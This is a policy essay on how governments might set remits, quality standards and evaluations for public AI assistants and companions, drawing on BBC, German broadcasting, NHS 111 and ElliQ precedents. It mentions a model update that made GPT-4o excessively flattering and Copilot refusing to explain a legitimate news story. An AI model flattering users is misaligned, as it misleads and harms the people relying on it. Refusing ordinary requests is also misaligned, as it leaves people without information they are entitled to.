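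The best test of an assistant's independence would be whether its answers on disputed subjects stayed the same after a change of government, apart from logged changes with good reasons. Passing this test would be better evidence than any clause in its charter, but collecting that evidence would take years, and the auditor would have to start before the election.

An auditor who finds an unexplained edit to the assistant's instructions also needs a way to challenge it. German broadcasters won in 2021 because they could go to court themselves and the court could order a remedy. The law governing an assistant could give its board and auditor the same right, and require the operator to restore the earlier instructions until a judge rules, unless that would endanger users.

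## What should the assistant be allowed to do?

Somebody has to decide what an assistant is for before an auditor can check whether it follows its instructions. Public broadcasters have faced a similar decision whenever they wanted to add a service their founders hadn't foreseen, such as a website or video on demand. Britain and Germany make them pass a formal test before they launch a major new service.

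### How broadcasters get permission for a new service

In 2007 Britain became the first country in Europe to introduce such a test, called the public value test. The BBC's managers proposed a service, and the BBC Trust, which then governed the corporation, decided whether to approve it. The Trust weighed the value to the public against Ofcom's estimate of the damage to the market. The BBC Trust's *Public Value Tests* gives the example of a new BBC radio network, which would offer listeners more choice but might take listeners and advertising from commercial stations. If the value seemed likely to outweigh the damage, the Trust consulted the public and then made its final decision.

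The Trust completed five tests. It approved on-demand and high-definition television in 2007 and, with conditions, a Gaelic service in 2008. It rejected a local video service in 2009 and ruled on a package of television and online changes in 2015. According to the academic article *Assessing the British Public Value Test*, the procedure worked well overall and won credibility with the BBC's competitors. But it mainly gave those competitors a way to raise concerns and did less to bring out the public interest.

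The Trust closed in 2017, and a public interest test replaced its procedure. Under Ofcom's *Guidance for assessing the impact of proposed changes* (2026), the BBC's Board must run this test on any "material" change. The Board must be satisfied that the change serves the BBC's mission, that the BBC has taken reasonable steps to remove unnecessary harm to competition, and that the public value justifies the remaining harm. It then sends the proposal to Ofcom, which makes the final decision. Ofcom can accept the Board's analysis or carry out its own competition assessment, normally within six months. It can also attach conditions or send the proposal back, but it can block a change only after a full assessment.

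These rules have become looser. Ofcom only recently gained the power to accept the Board's analysis without doing its own assessment. Its *Assessing the impact of proposed changes to the BBC's public service activities*, a consultation that closed in February 2026, proposed that new services should no longer automatically count as material. Some changes do not need the test at all. According to its *Monitoring the impact of the BBC's activities on competition*, Ofcom required no test for an expansion of Bitesize, the BBC's study website, that the BBC had assessed in July 2024.

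In Germany, a broadcaster's supervisory council, such as ZDF's Television Council, decides whether it may offer an online service. Managers must persuade the council that the service meets the democratic, social and cultural needs of society, that its quality adds something to competition among media, and that its cost is proportionate to the public benefit, as Zeitzmann (2021) explained in *Several public service broadcasters introduce three-step test for telemedia services*. The council gives the public at least six weeks to comment. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present and at least a majority of all members. The state government then checks that the decision is legal.

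The treaty behind this test (current text published by BLM, the Bavarian media regulator) lets a broadcaster try out a new service for six months without the test, as long as it limits the number of users. The treaty also bans some services outright, including dating and contact services, advice sections unconnected to a program, and software that the broadcaster doesn't need for its own services. It allows chats only if they help the broadcaster communicate with its audience. A German broadcaster would therefore probably need a new law to offer an AI companion, even if its whole council supported the idea.

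Both countries' tests exist largely to protect rival media, so they would miss much of what matters in a health assistant. If lonely people came to prefer a state companion to a commercial one, Ofcom's method would count the company's lost customers as harm, and heavy use of the state service might count as public value. Neither would measure whether those people were seeing their friends less. A test for assistants would need to include the effect on users, especially those who come to rely on the service.

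### BBC Jam

Competitors can push hard to limit a public service's remit, as the BBC learned when it launched BBC Jam, a free online service for pupils aged 5 to 16 that followed the school curriculum. According to *BBC Closes Down Online Education Service after Complaints of Unfair Competition* (Prosser, 2007), Jam had a budget of £150 million. The public value test didn't yet exist, but the BBC still needed approval from its governors, the culture secretary and the European Commission, which took until October 2003. The approvals came with extensive conditions to protect commercial publishers, and the BBC had to commission half the content from independent producers.

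Jam released its first lessons in January 2006 and had about 170,000 users when publishers complained to the government and the Commission that the BBC was breaking the conditions. The Commission wanted a special review on top of the one already due that year. The Trust thought two reviews in a row would be too bureaucratic and suspended the whole service from March 20, 2007. The BBC Trust (2007) said it was "not currently in a position to determine" whether the BBC had broken any condition, but that it couldn't ignore the allegations or the prospect of further challenges.

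Pupils had received little more than a tenth of the planned lessons. The BBC had spent about £96 million by the time it confirmed Jam's closure in May, according to informitv's *BBC in pickle over recovery from Jam project* (2008). The Trust had promised to put any replacement through the public value test, but none of the five tests it ran was for a school service.

Jam closed even though it had every approval it needed and nobody had found that it broke a rule. A government companion could face similar complaints from companies that sell companion apps. Its users would lose more than Jam's did, because a pupil could go back to a textbook, but a widower whose morning call suddenly stopped might feel abandoned.

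### How wide the existing remits are

GOV.UK Chat has a narrow remit, which its software enforces at several points. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a language model first sorts each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that official guidance can answer, and then picks from a fixed set of ways to respond. A filter blocks inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record of the system as it stood in a 2025 pilot, describes a second model that then checks the draft for advice and unsuitable language or tone. People have to opt in, and the answers link to the official pages behind them.

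GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% in the government's own tests (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Subject experts and automated tools counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, which means many of the failed answers were incomplete rather than false. Outsiders have found worse failures, including misleading answers about tax-free childcare and capital gains tax reported by the tax expert Dan Neidle (Horton, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, 2026).

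Limiting the assistant to official pages still seems to help. The Government Digital Service found that Chat scored higher than popular commercial assistants on questions about government. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested leading models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services and raised concerns about whether people could trust the answers.

The Government Digital Service largely sets the limits of this remit itself. The impact assessments in DSIT's record cover data protection and security, but not whether the government should offer the service or what it might displace. The team is already experimenting with AI that would complete tasks for people as well as answer questions. The BBC would have to consider whether a change of that size was material, and a German broadcaster would have to consult its council if the change altered the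 service's overall direction or intended audience.

The British health department's planned AI Health Coach would have a wider remit. *Exploring the potential of an AI Health Coach* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025) describes a tool to help people exercise, drink less, stop smoking, manage their weight and look after their mental wellbeing. The team found that many people lose momentum after starting to change a habit, and hoped personal reminders and progress tracking would help. It planned to test the idea on the NHS Better Health apps and websites, which almost 20 million people use each year, though some may be counted twice.

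Coaching is harder to limit than giving information. Drinking less is good advice for most heavy drinkers, but someone who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures after stopping suddenly. An assistant that coaches drinkers therefore has to find out whether someone is dependent before encouraging them to cut down, which is already a form of triage. The department's plans include safe ways to pass people to clinical support.

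Care calls and companions such as CareCall and ElliQ have the widest remit, because they can discuss almost any subject and conversation is part of their purpose. They also become a much larger part of a person's life. A companion that phones every morning talks to the same person 365 times a year. By comparison, about 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat some 15,000 questions, or roughly two each, in the first weeks after its quiet release in March 2026.

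### Why the limit is hard to hold

Operators can control what an assistant writes but not what people tell it. GOV.UK Chat's filter for personal details rejects messages that contain patterns such as an email address or a 16-digit card number. A message like "My husband died on Sunday" has no such pattern, so the filter lets it through.

People already bring personal problems to official channels that were never meant to solve them. When GDS announced the launch on its blog, one reader asked in the comments which photograph to attach to a citizenship form. Another asked for help with a visa account and gave passport and application numbers, which are left blank on the published page. A chatbot invites much more of this because it replies immediately and in sentences.

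The same has happened with commercial assistants on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that people turned to ChatGPT for search, coding and writing, but also for life advice and support, and that some of them were in serious distress. Government assistants may attract even more people in trouble. Benefits are among the most popular subjects on GOV.UK Chat, and people often need a benefit because they have lost a job, their health or a spouse. The US administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services (Washenko, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, 2026), so people will bring it all kinds of problems.

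### One conversation under three remits

Suppose a 45-year-old woman whose husband died five weeks ago asks a British government assistant whether she can get any money. Whatever its remit, the assistant should tell her about Bereavement Support Payment and warn her to claim within three months of the death to get the full amount. She thanks it and then writes, "I can't cope." She might mean the forms, the bills or the evenings without him, or she might be thinking of suicide.

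An assistant with a narrow remit shouldn't try to find out which. A short text that experts had written in advance would be better than a standard message that it can only answer questions about government guidance, which would be the worst reply. Samaritans, the charity that runs Britain's best-known crisis line, recommends such templates because they keep the tone consistent and reach people faster. The sample in its *Communicating with users in distress* acknowledges that the person seems to be having a difficult time and offers links to support. OpenAI has gone a little further by letting people contact a local crisis line with one click.

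The assistant should then return to the claim, because a grieving woman who gets only a helpline number may miss the deadline. The Government Digital Service hopes eventually to pass people to staff in the relevant department. That would help her if she needed help with the forms, but benefits staff are not crisis counselors. Even an assistant with a narrow remit therefore needs a written exception for distress, with a prepared reply and a way to reach somebody who can help.

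Under a middle remit, like the Health Coach's, the assistant would ask what she meant and whether she was thinking of ending her life. If she was, it would connect her to a crisis team. If she wasn't, it could break the claim into steps, suggest her family doctor or a bereavement charity, and offer to check in once a week for six weeks. This is probably the most useful response, but it requires memory and trained staff, and it may bring the service under medical device rules. An operator without staff on duty shouldn't let its assistant ask about suicide as if it could help, because if the person said yes, it could only display a phone number.

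An assistant with a wide remit would ask the same safety question and then keep talking. It could ask how she met her husband, phone her the next morning and remember the anniversary of his death. She might find this a great comfort at three in the morning, but she might also start telling the assistant things she would otherwise have told her sister, and nothing in the design would end the calls. A companion's remit would have to set out when the calls should become less frequent and require the assistant to encourage contact with other people.

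GOV.UK Chat could get most of the advantages of the middle remit without widening its own by offering to connect her to a separate health service, and doing so only if she agreed. She would then know that she was no longer talking to a chatbot for benefits questions, and the operator wouldn't have to train GOV.UK Chat to counsel bereaved people.

### Should a state offer company at all?

The first objection to a government AI companion is that people may come to depend on it. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* warns that many people use AI as a substitute for other emotional support, that they may increasingly rely on it, and that some have taken their own lives after harmful advice from a chatbot. The warning is about chatbots in general, but public ownership wouldn't remove these risks. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, the charity also asks the government to shorten long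 waits and remove the barriers that push people toward AI as a "last resort".

Even a perfectly safe companion could give the state undue influence over its users. Suppose a man has talked to one every day for three years and told it about his late wife and his bad knee, and one morning it mentions a new government health campaign. He may follow the advice because he thinks of the companion as a friend, which gives the state a kind of influence over him that no leaflet has. He may also be reluctant to complain about the service, or about the government that pays for it, for fear of losing the companion.

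Supporters can reply that people already confide in chatbots, and that a state that refuses to provide one leaves them to companies that profit from long conversations. In Mental Health UK's poll, some users said they felt less alone. A public remit could forbid the companion from trying to prolong conversations or promoting any government policy. It also seems harsh to deny a companion to people who want one, have nobody to phone, and could have it paid for by their taxes.

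Broadcasting gives this reply some support, since few people think public radio wrongs a lonely listener who feels that a presenter is a friend. But the presenter can't ask the listener about his wife or remember his answer. The precedent justifies spending public money on companionship, but it offers little guidance on an assistant that adapts to one person.

The case for a companion is strongest when someone has almost no contact with other people and asks for one, and much weaker when a government puts one in an app for everybody. Outcome studies can test whether companions reduce loneliness, but good results wouldn't resolve the worry about influence.

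Companionship should therefore be a separate service that people choose, not something added to an information assistant one feature at a time. The decision to offer it could follow a version of the German procedure, with a public comment period, a two-thirds vote by a council that includes older and bereaved people, and a trial with a limited number of users. If the council decided against a permanent service after six months, a person would have to phone or visit each user before the calls stopped, a step broadcasters never had to consider.

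## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

An assistant that is allowed to discuss vaccines and comfort widows can still get the facts wrong or offer comfort badly, so somebody has to set a standard and check answers against it. Public broadcasters give this job to editors and health services give it to clinicians, and the two groups would sometimes judge the same answer differently.

### Editors and clinicians

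Editors work from general principles. The BBC's guidelines require accuracy and due impartiality, where "due" means appropriate to the subject. A program about an election should give each main party a fair hearing, but a program about the planets need not include people who think the earth is flat. Program makers apply the guidelines themselves and refer hard cases to a more senior editor. Much of the checking happens after broadcast, when the BBC investigates complaints and publishes corrections. Outside experts also occasionally review a sample of its coverage of one subject, such as taxation.

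Clinicians work from specific recommendations. In England, a NICE committee reviews the research, consults on a draft and publishes a guideline. The guideline uses "offer" for treatments with strong evidence and "consider" for those with less certain evidence. Doctors may depart from it for a particular patient if they can explain why. For software, the NHS also requires a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer, and staff report incidents, including ones that nearly caused harm.

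A newspaper-style correction does little good when the mistake was made in a private conversation. If an assistant gives a woman the wrong dose of a medicine, she is unlikely to see a notice on the operator's website. The operator would have to find everyone who got that answer and contact them, as hospitals do when they discover a faulty test.

### When journalists marked AI answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, has applied the editorial method to AI on a large scale. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC co-led, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from people's real searches, such as how many had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own journalism where possible, and some added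 local questions.

The organizers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who marked the answers. For each criterion, a journalist recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked every significant issue for evidence. The journalists marked 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 answers to local questions. The figures below cover only the shared questions.

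| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert learns enough to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the reader can tell them apart | 6% |
| Editorializing | Whether the answer attributes added opinions to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's content |

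Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Gemini had the highest rate, at 76%, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

These scores are out of date. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and ChatGPT had a newer default model by the time the results came out that October. In the BBC's own share of the tests, the proportion of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it was still citing the October figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

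In a newer test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*). Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. That is a practical problem in health, because prescriptions are free in Scotland but most adults in England pay for them.

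Full Fact also scored consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer from day to day. A public assistant needs that criterion, though a broadcaster rarely does because everyone hears the same program.

A health service would need to make other changes to the editorial method before relying on it. The EBU's scale measures how badly an answer could mislead, but a clinical safety officer would also ask what could happen to the person misled. When the BBC asked about bird flu, ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as places with special poultry rules, although the rules covered all of England, Scotland and Wales. A farmer who relied on that answer could lose some hens, but an equally inaccurate answer about paracetamol could kill someone.

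Editors and clinicians might also score a refusal differently. Copilot wouldn't explain a major Norwegian news story about a small-town doctor accused of abusing patients, probably because it triggered a safety filter. The journalists counted this as a failure. A cautious health service might have preferred the refusal, but the person asking might have been one of the doctor's patients.

Checking a single answer this carefully took some journalists several hours, and the EBU acknowledges that the method relies too heavily on people to serve as a regular benchmark. Reviewing a sample can also miss rare but dangerous conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. A service that holds 100,000 conversations every evening could pass that review and still have nearly 100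 dangerous ones each time.

### Where an editor and a clinician would disagree

If a woman asks a government AI assistant about abortion, an editor would want the answer to represent the main views on a very divisive subject, while a clinician would treat her as a patient who needs to know what is legal, how the procedure works and where to go. British doctors may refuse to take part in abortions on grounds of conscience, but they must tell the patient that she can see another doctor. The clinical tradition lets individual doctors step aside, but it doesn't let them respond to a request for an appointment by debating abortion.

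Much of this conflict disappears if the operator separates factual questions from moral ones. "Where can I get an abortion?" has a factual answer, and moral arguments would only get in the way. Clinical knowledge can't settle "Is abortion wrong?", and a state service should describe the main views or decline to take a side. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the broadcasters published with their results, already treats separating fact from opinion as part of any good answer. "Should I have one?" is harder because it mixes factual and moral questions. The assistant could help the woman think through her reasons and give her the facts she asks for, but whoever writes the rule for that reply is making an ethical decision.

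Separating fact from opinion doesn't settle what an assistant should say about gender care, because clinicians disagree about the evidence. The American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for access to gender care in 2023. In March 2024 NHS England stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers to children, and a review by the pediatrician Hilary Cass then found the evidence for them weak. An assistant that followed only English guidance would have accurately told a 15-year-old what the NHS offers, but might have left the impression that doctors everywhere agreed. Reporting the disagreement, as an editor would, improves the answer.

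In 1998, Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in a paper that the journal later retracted. Afterward, news programs often paired a supporter with a critic, which did harm by making a fringe idea look like half of medical opinion. A 2011 review for the BBC Trust criticized the broadcaster for giving marginal views on science too much attention. Due impartiality requires editors to give weight to the evidence, so applying it properly would have prevented this false balance.

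The operator of a public assistant needs to publish a list of the subjects on which the assistant will describe a dispute, with reasons for each. Clinicians should judge whether the evidence is settled, and editors should judge whether the answer is fair to people who disagree about values. When they can't agree whether a question is about evidence or values, the operator should publish that disagreement too.

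### When the official page changes

Governments usually avoid deciding case by case what is true by restricting the assistant to official sources, as GOV.UK Chat and America.gov do. The software finds relevant passages in pages that officials have already approved, and the model writes its answer from them. This improves accuracy on most subjects, but the assistant is only as reliable as the pages it uses.

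On November 19, 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its page on vaccines and autism, which had accurately stated that studies showed no link. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, the new version says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, on the grounds that research hasn't ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. No study can rule out every possible harm, so by this test almost no medicine could be called safe.

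The evidence had not changed. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reported that Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long promoted the supposed link, has confirmed that he personally ordered the change, according to ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk, reportedly because of a deal with Senator Bill Cassidy.

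An assistant restricted to that page would have changed its answer too. On Tuesday a worried mother would have read that vaccines don't cause autism, and by the end of the week that nobody could be sure. Both answers would have had the same calm tone and a link to the same trusted agency. America.gov, which draws on Kennedy's agencies, launched ten months after the change.

Some of the usual safeguards would make this worse. If a second model checks that each draft matches the approved text, it would pass the misleading answer and reject the correct one as unsupported. An operator that measures only whether answers match official pages would give the misleading answer a perfect score. The EBU's criteria would catch the problem because journalists mark sourcing and accuracy separately, so the answer would do well on sourcing but fail on accuracy.

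"Use official sources" is a poor instruction for an AI assistant when the courts, the president and the CDC disagree, as they have over American vaccine advice. In March 2026, after pediatricians and others sued, a federal court temporarily blocked the health department's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026)). After a legal setback, President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children (Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). In July the CDC revised its autism page again, and Senator Cassidy agreed to support Erica Schwartz, the nominee to lead the agency, but the page still called the autism statement not evidence-based (Funk (2026), *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*). The Senate confirmed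 Schwartz in August without settling whether she would protect the agency's scientific independence from Kennedy (SEJ's *Senate Confirms CDC Head After Debate Over Her Independence Of RFK Jr* (2026)).

An operator could reduce the risk by approving several independent sources, such as medical societies and other countries' health agencies. If the sources conflicted, the assistant would explain what the government advises, who disagrees and what the evidence shows. Software could also compare each approved page with its previous version and hold back any change in medical advice until a clinician had read it. The hold would have to be short, because official advice can change quickly. In April 2020 the CDC reversed its advice and began recommending face coverings for the public, and an assistant that waited a month for wider agreement would have given outdated advice during an epidemic.

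The assistant would report the official advice in full even when the clinical panel disagreed, and the government could publish its reasons. This responds to the objection that an unelected panel should not contradict an elected government on the government's own service. The choice of panel is a bigger weakness. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. A clinical panel offers little protection if the health secretary can replace its members at will, so the health-line model would need something like the appointment rules of public broadcasting.

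### Rules that the supplier writes

Companies also train their models to follow company rules, which shape every answer before a public body adds its system prompt. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and the company removed much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

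For a public body, this makes the supplier's rules shorter but harder to turn into a checklist. It also raises the question of whose intent the model should follow. A health department may want its page repeated, while the mother wants to know whether her baby is safe.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, sets standards similar to an editor's. The January 2026 version calls for even-handed treatment of contested political questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. It lets operators limit Claude to certain subjects but not turn it against its users. A Claude model instructed to rely on the CDC page might therefore repeat the text, add a warning, or alternate between the two, and the operator could find out only by testing it.

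If the model added the warning, a private company would have corrected a government's health advice. Parents would be better off in this case, but Anthropic is also unelected, and its next correction might be wrong. The public body should at least know where the supplier's rules conflict with its own, and publish those conflicts.

Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattery. A government service on the same model could have started praising bad decisions without any change to its system prompt, its sources or the supplier's published rules. The contract with the supplier should therefore let the operator stay on a tested version and rerun its own tests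 before accepting a new one.

### What emotional support needs

Flattery does more damage in emotional support than in news. The EBU toolkit lists it as a type of oversensitivity to the wording of a question. That description fits a leading question about a politician, but it fits less well when a lonely man says that his daughter never calls because she is selfish. The assistant can take his hurt seriously without agreeing that she is selfish, since it hasn't heard her side.

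An operator could test for flattery with pairs of conversations. In one, a husband describes an argument with his wife and asks whether he was right. In the other, the wife does the same. If the assistant sides with both of them, it is flattering them. Testers could also check how it handles more dangerous beliefs, for example by having a simulated user insist that the neighbors are poisoning the water. A good reply would acknowledge the fear, avoid confirming the plot and encourage the person to talk to someone who can help.

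Neither broadcasters nor clinicians have a ready standard for users' dependence. Broadcasters are pleased when people come back every day. Clinicians know the problem, and therapists often agree on a number of sessions in advance, but an assistant has no scheduled sessions and is always available. Its rules could forbid it to say that it misses the user, act hurt after an absence or present itself as a better listener than friends and family. If a user mentions a sister, it could ask about her the next week. Reviewers would have to read several weeks of one person's conversations to judge dependence, because each reply might look harmless on its own.

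Public assistants also need rules for ending conversations. A commercial companion may reply to "good night" with another question. A legally cautious one may end the conversation as soon as somebody mentions suicide, leaving the person alone when they may most need help. A public assistant should accept the first goodbye unless a risk remains unresolved. If the person talked about dying earlier, it should ask directly how things are now and try to bring in a human helper before they leave. It should never end a conversation just because it has reached a length limit, and it should warn people well before any limit applies.

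Operators could write scripts for all of these situations and score the replies, but scores can replace judgment. An assistant could avoid every forbidden phrase and still sound bureaucratic. Malik, Khorana and Dreher (2026), in *Governing diversity through AI*, argue that public broadcasters' use of AI moves trust away from relationships and toward standards, audits and compliance. They studied diversity policy through published documents, without interviews, but suggest the idea could extend to health.

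Clinicians can judge whether a reply was dangerous, and editors can judge whether it was accurate and fair. People who have called a crisis line or lived alone for years are better placed to judge whether it helped. They should score a sample of test conversations alongside the professionals, and the operator should publish their scores separately. If the scores were averaged, a high safety rating from clinicians could hide the fact that these people found the service cold.

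## Do state-provided assistants and health lines help the people who use them?

People who have lived alone for years can judge whether a reply would comfort them, but they can't tell from the reply whether the person who received it was less lonely three months later. To find that out, researchers have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't get the service. England did this for its 111 line, but almost nobody has done it for a government AI companion.

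### The 111 pilots

Four areas of England started running the 111 health line in autumn 2010. A team from Sheffield University compared them with three areas that had no 111 line, using records from the two years before the launch and the year after. The seven areas had 3.6 million people in total. Ambulance use varies with the weather and many other factors, and the comparison areas let the team separate those changes from the effect of the new line.

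The government expected 111 to take pressure off emergency services, but the team's paper, *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), found no overall change in emergency department visits, urgent care visits or calls to the ambulance service. The monthly number of incidents in which an ambulance reached a patient was 2.9% higher than expected, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.0% to 4.8%. *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O’Cathain and colleagues, 2012) put the increase at 29 extra incidents per 1,000 calls triaged. The pilots triaged about 277,000 calls that year, which would mean around 8,000 extra incidents.

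Since ambulance calls didn't rise, a larger share of them must have led to an ambulance being sent. One likely reason is that 111 handlers, guided by deliberately cautious software, could send an ambulance without anyone checking the decision. An AI assistant with similarly cautious rules could have the same effect on a larger scale. But the study counted ambulance journeys and didn't measure recoveries, so it can't show how many of the extra patients needed an ambulance.

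In surveys, 73% of callers were very satisfied with 111 and another 19% quite satisfied, though only 41% of the people who got the nine-month questionnaire returned it. But phone surveys of about 28,000 members of the public before and after the launch found no change in satisfaction with urgent care. Turner and colleagues also estimated that 111 cost the pilot areas an extra £307,000 a month overall, with a 21% chance that it saved money. People can be happy with a service that doesn't do what the government set it up to do. Evidence for the NHS App's triage tool should therefore go beyond the shorter phone queues and steady satisfaction found in its one-practice trial.

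The evaluation of the 111 pilot was limited because areas were not randomly assigned, 111 handled a small share of urgent care, and the older NHS Direct line was still running alongside it. The first year may also have been too early to judge the service. The evaluators thought a national service that replaced NHS Direct might save money, but warned that this depended on many assumptions.

Before the NHS 111 pilots had opened, the government that took office in May 2010 set a deadline of April 2013 for national rollout. The final evaluation came out in autumn 2012, when local health services were already building their own 111 lines. *Potential issues with NHS111 were lost in rush to roll it out*, the evaluators' article in The Conversation, reports that many of the services that launched near the deadline left calls unanswered or kept people waiting a long time for a clinician. A parliamentary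 committee concluded that the government had acted "prematurely and without a sufficiently sound evidence base". England has now also set a deadline for the NHS App's triage tool.

Later research on 111 is mixed. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* cites some studies suggesting that the line adds to demand and others suggesting that it prevents many unnecessary emergency visits. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers, or 18%, hung up before reaching an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*. An AI assistant would answer at once, which may be its clearest advantage over a phone line.

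### ElliQ and the 95%

The best-known result for a state-provided companion is that ElliQ, the talking device that New York gives to older residents, reduces loneliness by 95%. The state's Office for the Aging and the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, jointly announced the figure in August 2023 (Wessling, 2023, *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot*), and *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeated it in February 2026.

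The office's director, Greg Olsen, described the number more carefully in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023), saying that 95% of users reported some reduction in loneliness. The number almost certainly doesn't mean that people became 95% less lonely, because someone who felt slightly better would count the same as someone whose life had changed.

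The figure comes from 107 New Yorkers who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*. The paper's authors include Intuition Robotics' chief executive. Its account of the survey method gives several reasons for caution:

- ElliQ itself put the questions to users. A person who thinks of the device as a friend may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped.
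- The survey asked people to look back and say whether they felt less lonely. It didn't compare a loneliness score from before the device arrived with one from afterward.
- Anyone who gave up in the first month was left out.
- There was no comparison group. Many people get a companion when they are at their loneliest, for example after a death, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

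A wider survey covered 173 users from several programs, some of whom were also in the New York sample. Of these, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. The company had approached 278 users, and those who replied used the device on more days than those who didn't. ElliQ's own blog gives 95.9% for a survey with the same 173 respondents, but it may have counted milder answers that the paper left out.

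The survey could also record harm as success. Martha Lipham, a wheelchair user in Elmira, told WAMC for its story *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* that she had skipped bingo night to stay home and talk to ElliQ. She loves the device and would presumably say that it makes her less lonely, but she now sees fewer people. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at Northwell Health, told the station that a non-human companion could damage the social life of an extremely lonely person. Another user, Rosemary Uzzo, found a Facebook group of ElliQ owners and wanted to organize gatherings. To distinguish these two outcomes, a survey would need a question about how many people each woman saw that week.

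ElliQ may still work. People keep using it, often 30 or more times a day, and some credit it with getting them through bereavement. The survey is good evidence that most people who keep the device like it, but it can't show how lonely they would have been without it, and Broadbent and colleagues call for randomized trials. Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults in reducing loneliness* lists a randomized trial in which the control group waits for the device. The trial was registered before the New York program began, but the 2024 paper reported no results from it. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting older people for another ElliQ study (UTMB, 2026).

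New York could have run a good trial itself at little extra cost. It planned to give out 834 devices and had placed only a little over 300 by September 2023, so hundreds of people were going to wait anyway. If the state had chosen at random who got a device first and interviewed everyone before and after, it could have compared two groups of about 417 people, enough to detect a fairly small effect. WAMC put the cost of the two-year rollout at $1.4 million, or about $1,700 per device, and the state still can't say how much the devices helped.

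### South Korea's care calls

South Korea has used AI calls more widely than any other country in these studies, and its researchers have measured more. The most encouraging result comes from *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which followed 80 people with dementia in Seoul. Their average age was 80, and most lived alone. CareCall phoned them twice a week for 31 weeks. The median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6.0, and 15 of the 34 people with symptoms of major depression moved to a milder category. The median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10.

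Dementia usually gets worse over seven months, so any gain in memory is interesting. But the one-point gain is small, and people may do better on a test they have taken before. Scores for attention and language didn't improve overall, and the men's attention scores fell. The study had no control group, and the participants were in contact with a local dementia center, which may have helped them in other ways. Some of the authors worked for Naver Cloud, part of the company that makes CareCall.

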